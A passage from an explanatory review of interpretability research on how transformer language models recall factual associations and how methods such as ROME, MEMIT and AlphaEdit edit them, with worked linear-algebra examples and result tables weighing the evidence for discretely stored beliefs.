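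If the information at "Needle" covers many properties, the model must somehow select the one needed to complete the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J do this. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completes with "Apple". Their account of recall has three steps.

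First, the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. Geva and colleagues converted this hidden state into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave a share of only 4.1%, so little of this information was present at the start. Cancelling the early MLP layers' contributions, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention's contributions reduced it by less than 30%.

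Next, information about the relation reaches the last token, apparently before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to certain earlier words over a window of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL). Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, while blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, an effect that peaked in later layers.

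Finally, attention extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top-ranked word was the model's final answer. MLP layers did this in only 31.3%. On average, the right word was only about the thousandth most prominent in the subject's hidden state before attention brought it to the top, so attention was doing more than passing on an answer that already stood out.

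Selective use, one condition for a discrete belief, looks more plausible here than it did for Network A, because the enriched state makes many associations available and a later step draws on the relevant one. But the lasting basis of a fact, which bears on another condition, looks less compact. Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links held hundreds each. The association between Beats Music and Apple might therefore depend both on early MLP layers that make "Apple" retrievable and on a head in a higher layer that retrieves it.

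Some of this evidence is approximate. Ranking the vocabulary from a hidden state is unreliable in the early layers. Blocking attention in some layers doesn't remove information that earlier layers have already moved, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention across a range of layers at once to reduce this problem.

### Answers as sums

Selection turned out to be less tidy than this. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A transformer's final hidden state is a sum of what its components have added, so they could estimate how much each component directly raised the score of each possible next word. Four kinds of component turned out to push towards "Italy":

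- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, including Spain and Italy, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers also raise many words that fit the relation.

Suppose the subject heads raise the scores of "Rome" and "Italy" by 3 points each, and the relation heads raise the scores of "Spain" and "Italy" by 2 points each. "Italy" then has the highest total, 5 points, although each group of heads raised another word just as much. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, and found that most of the mechanisms could not have done the task alone.

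The subject heads also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds substantial support for "basketball". The association with basketball is active and has an effect, but other contributions outweigh it. In Clouseau's case, one belief was supposed to be able to play no part while another produced the result. Here, associations are involved to different degrees, though there is still a fact about how much each one contributed.

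Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of relation heads with their outputs from prompts about other subjects, and performance did not fall on average. Part of the support for "Italy" therefore comes from a general tendency to name countries, not from a stored link between Italy and the Colosseum. An experimenter who attributed all the support for the right answer to the stored link would overestimate the link's contribution. However, the study used a small set of handwritten prompts, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

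Later work found similar sharing in other tasks. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) looked at questions with several right answers, which a model must list without repeating any. Most attention heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing answers, rather than to just one of these jobs. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports that even after an edit to one fact, support for the new answer is spread across many middle and late attention layers.

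### Other model families

Most of the early experiments used GPT-style models from 2019 to 2021. Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and found the same two regions, with attention playing a larger role in the first few layers at the last subject token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly answered prompts. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers generally helped most. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of restoring early MLP layers.

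A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state but held one kind of layer to its corrupted values, choosing the layers where the effects had been most concentrated. They then measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
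| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the Qwen-based models depend on their MLP layers as heavily as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues reply that information can get around a blocked attention layer. In a third test, they set the outputs of five neighboring layers to zero. Removing early attention this way substantially damaged the Qwen-based models. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

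The results better support a weaker conclusion, that recall in these models needs early attention. At the last subject token, early attention combines the parts of a name. A model that cannot combine "Space" with "Needle" will fail to recall the tower's city, wherever the city is stored. Meng and colleagues had suggested that shallower models might have to combine the parts within a layer or two, which would make attention there look especially important. The pattern also varied within model families. In one of the LLaMA models, zeroing early attention did the clearest damage.

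*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that generate text by filling in masked words in any order, alongside ordinary left-to-right models. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly due to MLP layers, and a late site at the answer, mainly due to attention. In a left-to-right model, the last subject token is the first position where the full name is available. Masked diffusion models can draw on words on both sides, so this is not the only reason the token matters. Here too, restoring a single layer's contribution had little effect, and several neighboring layers had to be restored together.

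Many recent models replace each large MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This seems to allow a fact to be located more precisely, since one expert might be responsible for it. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested two such models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight and uses two. They measured how far the score of the right answer exceeded that of a chosen wrong one. They selected a layer and an expert using 128 facts, then tested that choice on 128 others.

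In the Qwen model, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the recovery that the whole layer produced. Inserting this expert's contribution from a different fact gave no benefit, which rules out a general boost to any answer. But restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, the selected expert helped less than the other expert active in the same layer. The pair that the router chose did better than other pairs, so the effect came from the two experts together.

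Lu and colleagues restored experts only at the last position of the prompt, where a model assembles its answer, and they state that their results do not identify where knowledge is stored. Such tests can also easily pick up something other than recall. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and the right answer, "Virginia", is already in the subject's name. Their selection method also favored experts with a general role, because it considered only those that the router had used for at least half of the first 128 facts. An expert used that often cannot be the store for any one of those facts, though some of its units might be.

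## How does a rank-one edit change a single fact?

Causal tracing does not change a model's weights. To test whether the middle MLP layers store facts in their weights, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one such layer and checked whether the model then gave a new answer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can make GPT-2 XL output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

ROME changes only $W_{proj}$ (written $W$ below), the second matrix of a single MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat the activity of all 6,400 units in the layer together as one key, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each unit as a separate memory entry. Multiplying the key by $W$ gives a value, the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. On this view, one matrix can hold many key-value pairs without a separate unit for each.

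### The three steps

1. Find a key for the subject. The model generates 50 short random texts. The experimenter puts each of them in front of "Space Needle" and records the activity of the layer's units at "Needle". The average is the key $k_*$. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever text happens to come first.
2. Find a value for the new fact. The experimenter searches for a vector $v_*$ that would make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The Space Needle is located in the city of" if the layer produced it at "Needle". The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. No weights have changed yet.
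3. Insert the pair. The experimenter replaces $W$ with a new matrix $W'$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The top of the fraction is the difference between the value the experimenter wants and the value the layer now gives. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by the same difference multiplied by a single number:

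$$p(k_*, k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

If this number is zero, the edit doesn't affect the output for $k$. If it is 0.5, the output for $k$ moves in the same direction as the output for the edited subject, but half as far.

The matrix $C$ controls how large these side effects are. It equals $KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, so it records which directions those keys tend to point in. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Many matrices would turn $k_*$ into $v_*$. Assuming that training has already fitted $W$ to the existing pairs as well as possible, the formula gives the one that adds the least total squared error on those pairs. In effect, $C^{-1}$ turns the change away from directions that are common among the other keys.

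The edit is "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. Specifying the change in GPT-2 XL takes only 8,000 numbers, but the change can alter all ten million or so entries of $W$. So even a successful edit doesn't identify one number, or one small group of numbers, as the place where the fact is stored.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have two dimensions and $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. One subject has the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and another has $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The aim is to change the value of $k_1$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a difference of $(-1, 1)$, without changing the value of $k_2$.

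An edit that ignored $C$ would use $k_1$ itself as the direction of the change. The two keys overlap by 0.6, so the output for $k_2$ would shift by 0.6 of the change made to $k_1$. Building $C$ from the two keys gives:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_1 = (1,\ -0.75), \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction $(1, -0.75)$ is perpendicular to $k_2$, since $1 \times 0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. The edit therefore gives $k_1$ its new value without changing the output for $k_2$.

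Now suppose the matrix also holds a third pair, with the key $k_3 = (0, 1)$. The edit just described would shift that pair's output by $-0.75$ of the change to $k_1$. Adding $k_3$ to $C$ changes the direction to $(0.82, -0.24)$ and spreads the damage:

| Key | Output before | Edit without $C$ | $C$ from two keys | $C$ from three keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = (1, 0)$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
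| $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.23, 1.17) |
| $k_3 = (0, 1)$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.29, 0.71) |

With all three keys in $C$, the outputs for $k_2$ and $k_3$ shift by about 0.37 and $-0.29$ of the change made to $k_1$. No other edit to this matrix has a smaller total squared error, but it still changes both neighbors. Because $k_2$ equals $0.6k_1 + 0.8k_3$, any matrix that gives $k_1$ a new value must also change the output for at least one of the other two. Network A had the same limitation with "Dogs have fur".

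### More facts than dimensions

Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, so at most 6,400 of them can be independent. The test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME has 20,391 subjects, so their keys cannot all be independent. Models fit in more keys by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, an edit to one fact interferes with others.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap by calculating $p$ for pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer of every model they examined had some overlap. Most values of $p$ were very close to zero, but a few were much larger. A single edit should therefore leave most facts almost untouched and shift a handful noticeably. Larger models had less overlap, which suggests that extra capacity lets them store facts further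 apart.

Keys overlap partly for lack of room, but also because subjects share features. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) point out in *SUIT* that the key for "Chrome" includes both features specific to Chrome and features it shares with many other names, such as being a proper noun. An edit that uses the whole key can also affect subjects that have only the shared features in common with Chrome. Their method removes the shared part before calculating the change, and it preserved unrelated facts much better than earlier methods while inserting new ones about as well. Some of the unintended changes from a ROME edit therefore come from how ROME chooses its key, and are little evidence of how separately the model stores its facts.

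### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns a lower probability than the truth. They scored the edits in three ways. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score measures generalization by applying the same test to reworded prompts. The neighborhood score measures specificity by testing whether the model still prefers the original object for other subjects that share it. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model should still prefer "Seattle" for other things in Seattle.

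These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Further training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

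Ordinary training on the new statement either changed the model's answers about neighboring subjects too or, with a limit on how far the weights could move, failed on most paraphrases. ROME did well on both tests, though its neighborhood score was slightly lower than the unedited model's, by 2.7 percentage points.

Edits to knowledge neurons barely worked, though the method may have been at a disadvantage. Dai and colleagues developed it on BERT, and it chooses units by integrated gradients, which had given scattered results in GPT-2 XL. Still, the comparison suggests that a fact in GPT-2 XL is easier to change through a pattern across a whole layer than through a few units.

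The scores only compare the probabilities of two words, so Meng and colleagues also looked at longer passages. In one case, they inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. Before the edit, the model wrote that he often collaborated with Marie Curie on radiation research. Afterward, it wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit didn't change the model's description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after. When edited with another method, MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

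The vaccine was not part of the edit. ROME had optimized its value vector to produce "medicine" after one kind of prompt, and the model then wrote about Curie as it might write about a medical researcher. An edit that only attached a word to a phrase would not have had this effect. In a further test with 50 edits, 15 volunteers compared ROME's text with text from the limited form of further training. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

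The new facts are less secure when a prompt casts doubt on them. Cao and colleagues tested 120 CounterFact edits with two kinds of prompt that introduced uncertainty or challenged the new fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits had all succeeded on the original prompts, but the model gave the new answer only 36% of the time with one kind of prompt and 7% with the other. It's hard to say how much of this weakness comes from the editing, because Cao and colleagues report no comparable figures for facts the models learned in training, and Sokol and colleagues found that some models retract even 2 + 2 = 4 under pressure.

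### Editing thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated use soon causes trouble. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that it worked well for up to ten successive edits to GPT-J but began to degrade at 32. They developed a successor, MEMIT, that inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For a batch of edits, the change to one layer is:

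$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here the columns of $K_1$ are the keys for the new facts, and $R$ contains the differences between their new and current values. $C_0$ plays the same role as $C$ in ROME, with a multiplier that sets how much weight the old associations get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of the same calculation. ROME requires the layer to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error in the new values so that the old ones change less.

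After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, the model had an efficacy score of 98.9%, a paraphrase score of 88.6% and a neighborhood score of 73.7%. The unedited model's neighborhood score was 83.5%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, all three scores were about 50%, the same as choosing at random between the old and new objects.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old associations more strictly. It changes the matrix only in directions perpendicular to every protected key, so multiplying the change by any of those keys gives zero. These directions form the null space. In the two-dimensional example, protecting $k_2$ leaves one direction, the same $(1, -0.75)$ that ROME found. Protecting $k_3$ as well leaves none, so the edit becomes impossible.

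Real models have the same difficulty in a milder form. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected directions from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat as free any direction that the keys barely use, so the mathematical guarantee holds only approximately. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. But its neighborhood score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, so many facts that should have stayed the same changed.

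Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to about 50% in all four models they tested. In GPT-J it was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but they couldn't tell whether the model had really recovered. They also found that the edited models often produced incoherent text even when the standard scores were high, but couldn't rule out a fault in the published code. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Gemma 2, possibly because Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the hidden state, a step that the edit's formulas don't include.

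### When the model has to answer freely

The usual tests make editing look more successful than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to insert the right answers to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, making one edit at a time. When the model had to answer in its own words, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, whereas the same methods score about 96% on standard editing tests.

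The average somewhat understates ROME's performance because it includes two methods that add new components to the model and leave its original weights unchanged. Those methods scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, still far below the 95.5% and 92.9% they scored on the same questions in the usual test.

Two features of the usual test account for most of the gap. It supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the later ones, so an early mistake can't lead to others. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues changed these features one at a time when testing Llama-3-8b. When the model generated its own tokens but the test still cut the answer to length, a judge accepted 95.4% of the answers produced after ROME edits. When the output ran until the model ended it, the figure fell to 47.8%. One edited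 model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. Another gave "April 1st" as the end of April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

In cases like these, the model has retrieved the new answer but can't use it normally in a sentence. This may be partly because ROME's search for a value vector optimizes for producing the answer and not for the text that follows. Some of the problem may also come from how the model behaves without instructions, since adding task instructions raised ROME's score from 47.8% to 55.6%. Either way, producing the right word is weaker evidence of a belief than it seemed from the original scores.

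### Collapse after many edits

Editing the same model repeatedly gave much worse results. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly when they had to generate the answers themselves. The researchers used a corrected version of ROME because the original code calculated keys inconsistently. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an earlier study of GPT-J, found that neighborhood scores fell steadily as edits accumulated, and that the model also forgot facts inserted by earlier edits. It forgot about a third as many of these facts with MEMIT as with ROME.

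Editing can badly damage a model while its editing scores stay perfect. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports 1,000 successive edits in five combinations of model and method. Every edit still succeeded at the end, but three of the five edited models had fallen to about the level of guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A Qwen model fell to that level after editing with AlphaEdit but scored 60.5% after editing with MEMIT.

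Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason for such failures, because small amounts of interference add up. But superposition can't be the whole explanation, since MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts at once into a model that has just as much of it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares inserting facts all at once with inserting them one after another. The upper limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and logarithmically if each edit takes some account of them. The limit stops growing with an update the paper derives, which gives the same matrix after every edit as inserting all the facts so far in one batch.

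These limits describe the worst case, but they fit what happens in practice. In Llama 3 8B, batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 when applied in sequence. *BetaEdit* (2026) also reports that several methods remained effective through 10,000 successive edits once they better protected earlier edits. The collapse is therefore due to the editing procedure at least as much as to the way models store facts, which makes it weak evidence against discrete beliefs.

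### Representation shattering

A more serious objection comes from edits that damage the relations among a model's representations. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. They arranged the same entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Each fact stated which entity lay one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another in a given ring. The trained model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each ring. It could also work out facts absent from its training data, and its hidden states formed rings that matched the data.

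They then used ROME to correct facts that the model had got wrong. Accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points on average, in the edited ring and in the other two, even though such a correction should make the model's representation of the rings more consistent. When they replaced a correct fact with a false one, the damage depended on how far the false answer was from the correct one. Moving the answer one place along the ring lowered accuracy on facts about another ring by about 2 points, while moving it two places lowered it by about 67.

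Nishi and colleagues call the accompanying distortion of the hidden states representation shattering. They measured it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

$D_\varnothing$ is the table of distances in the original model, $D_*$ is that table after the edit, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of zero means no distance has changed. In the experiment with corrections, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost. ROME's formula suggests one reason that distance matters. For a given overlap between keys, the change to every other output is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one, and that difference is probably larger when the two answers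 are far apart in the ring.

The model was tiny and its facts were unusually interdependent, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what one edit does to a large model. But Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that August is eight months after January. The model's hidden states for the months had formed a ring, which became more distorted as the false answers went from one month off to three. The model's accuracy on a general reasoning test also declined.

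It would be strange to store facts about the months separately, because a ring encodes the distance between every pair of months at once. An edit that treats one of those distances as separate can only succeed by distorting the ring. The Space Needle's location may not belong to any such structure, which could be why changing it does so little harm. Some of a model's facts may be much closer to discrete beliefs than others.

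### What the edits support

Editing gives clearer evidence that a stored fact is lasting than that it meets the other conditions for a discrete belief. The new answer comes from the altered weights, not from the prompt, and the weights stay altered while the model processes text about other things.

Facts in these models are partly separable. ROME can replace nearly any fact in CounterFact while leaving most others approximately unchanged, so it comes close to passing the word-processor test. That is better than anything Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected of a network like theirs. However, overlapping keys make exact separation impossible for many facts, and facts like those about the months don't seem to be separate at all. An edit also shows only that a model can store the *new* association separably. The model may have stored the original differently, especially since edits can also succeed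 at layers that causal tracing does not identify.

The evidence about what an edit changes is mixed. The passage about Curie and the vaccine suggests that the model uses the new fact as one about Curie's profession, whatever the wording. But the answers that run on into nonsense suggest that some edits do little more than make a word very likely. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model does not change how it completes a sentence that starts with the city.

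None of these scores directly measures whether the model uses an edited fact in inference only when it is relevant. ROME's key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the edited layer produces the new value whenever the Space Needle is mentioned, even in a sentence about its height. Any selection has to happen later, in the attention layers. To test whether the model can reason from the new location, an experimenter would have to ask about something that follows from it, such as which country the tower is in.

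## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

Causal tracing points to the middle MLP layers at the end of a subject's name, and ROME can change a fact by editing one of those layers. The obvious conclusion is that the layer stored the fact. But a successful edit supports this conclusion only if the edit would have been less likely to work at a layer that did not store it. Bayes' rule makes the point precise:

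$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\neg S \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \neg S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

Here $S$ is the hypothesis that the layer stores the fact, and $E$ is the event that an edit there succeeds. The first fraction on the right measures how much that success should raise confidence in $S$. If edits succeed equally often at layers that do not store the fact, the fraction is 1 and the success is no evidence of storage.

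### Edits at other layers

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only by averaging over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them one fact at a time. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP contributions of five neighboring layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers, from the first to the last (the 28th).

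They measured success by a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of the possible increase of 0.8, so it scores 87.5%.

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME's edits still worked, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

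When nearly every score is close to 100%, tracing has little variation to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explained presumably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But these same high scores almost everywhere undermine the inference from editing to storage, because they put the first fraction in Bayes' rule close to 1.

Inserting a new fact might also be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks:

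- erasing a fact, by lowering the probability of the right answer
- amplifying a fact, by raising that probability further
- making the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject
- making the model give the right answer even though noise hides the subject

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of further training. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. The tracing results were of almost no use even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to help. They helped most with the last task, which has no practical purpose but closely resembles causal tracing.

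### Overriding and replacing

An edit at layer 6 can change a fact that traces to layer 18 because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. A new contribution can outweigh the old ones without removing them. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 point to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 9 points to the score for "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", even though the weights that support "Seattle" are unchanged.

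Hase and colleagues suggested an explanation of this kind: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." It fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues thought it would still be surprising if true, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and they left it for others to test.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether the original facts survive. They trained a "mask", a fixed pattern of entries to set to zero in the edited matrix. They used the same mask for 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model, and adjusted it until the original answers came back with as little other change as possible. They then applied it to 1,700 edits that had played no part in the training:

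| Model | Entries set to zero | Original answer preferred, before mask | Original answer preferred, after mask | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% | 66% |

Similar masks restored the original answer for 70 to 78% of new MEMIT edits. Setting entries to zero cannot supply a fact that the mask was never trained on, so the information behind most of these answers must have survived the edit. But the new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so some restored answers may be good guesses based on the relation rather than surviving facts about the subject.

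Holmov and colleagues also examined how the edits suppress the original answers. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had pushed towards original answers before. Attention in later layers responded to this unusually strong signal, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed most of the excess attention. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most ROME edits therefore seem to rely on this attention, although more than a third still worked without it.

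An edit that overrides a fact is much weaker evidence that the fact was stored separately than one that replaces it would be, because an edit can override one fact even if its storage overlaps with that of other facts.

### Random locations

An experimenter might try to strengthen the evidence by comparing edits at the suspected location with edits at random ones. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how this comparison can mislead. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had picked out the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting the activity of these heads made the model more truthful, and shifting the activity of random sets of 16 heads worked much less well.

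But the method for choosing the shift was crude. Wang and Veitch replaced it with a small trained change to the weights, restricted to the chosen heads. The 16 selected heads then did about as well as unrestricted training, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched unrestricted training, though none of the five had looked promising on the original measure. The random heads had failed at first because the edits were poor, so their failure was little evidence about where the model represents truthfulness.

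Truthfulness is a general tendency that many parts of a model can probably influence, so this result may not hold for single facts in MLP layers. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) provide a closer case in *Behemoth*, where they trained a model with only 31 million parameters from scratch on invented triples of subject, relation and object. The model learned six relations for each of roughly 120,000 subjects, with the objects chosen at random. It had six blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, and training just one of these layers further was enough to change a fact while preserving the rest.

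Causal tracing pointed to the first MLP layer at the subject, which was also the best layer for ROME to edit. But when the researchers used further training to change ten facts, editing the last MLP layer or the last attention layer could work as well. So the best layer to edit depended partly on the editing method, but where a fact was originally stored cannot depend on how someone later edits it.

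### Neurons for grammar

Evidence from knowledge neurons has a different weakness. Dai and colleagues' method looks for units that affect a particular answer, whether or not that answer expresses a fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to grammar, testing BERT on sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses".

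The method found one unit for the singular and another for the plural. The plural unit qualified as a knowledge neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". Setting it to zero also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", which the search had not included. The grammatical units were in the same upper layers as the factual ones, and their scores for how narrowly the method localized them were in the same range.

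These results show that a unit's effect on an answer does not establish whether the unit represents a fact, a grammatical rule or a habit of wording, so calling it a "knowledge neuron" adds no information. The factual units could still have factual content, because a method that finds whatever a network has stored should find grammatical patterns as well as facts.

Niu and colleagues found that setting the plural unit to zero also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, but "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the unit seems to track which words usually go together as well as grammatical number. Editing the units changed the probabilities considerably but reversed the model's preference in at most 5.2% of cases.

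ROME's edits were also sensitive to wording. After an edit changed the answer to "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer", GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In a larger test, the researchers changed people's fields of work and then asked for their occupations. If an edit changed Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, for example, the model should call him a linguist. The edits succeeded on the original wording at least 99.8% of the time, but GPT-2 XL gave the matching occupation only 52% of the time and LLaMA-2 7B only 58%. When the researchers changed a country's capital and then reversed the question, the success rate was 24–34%.

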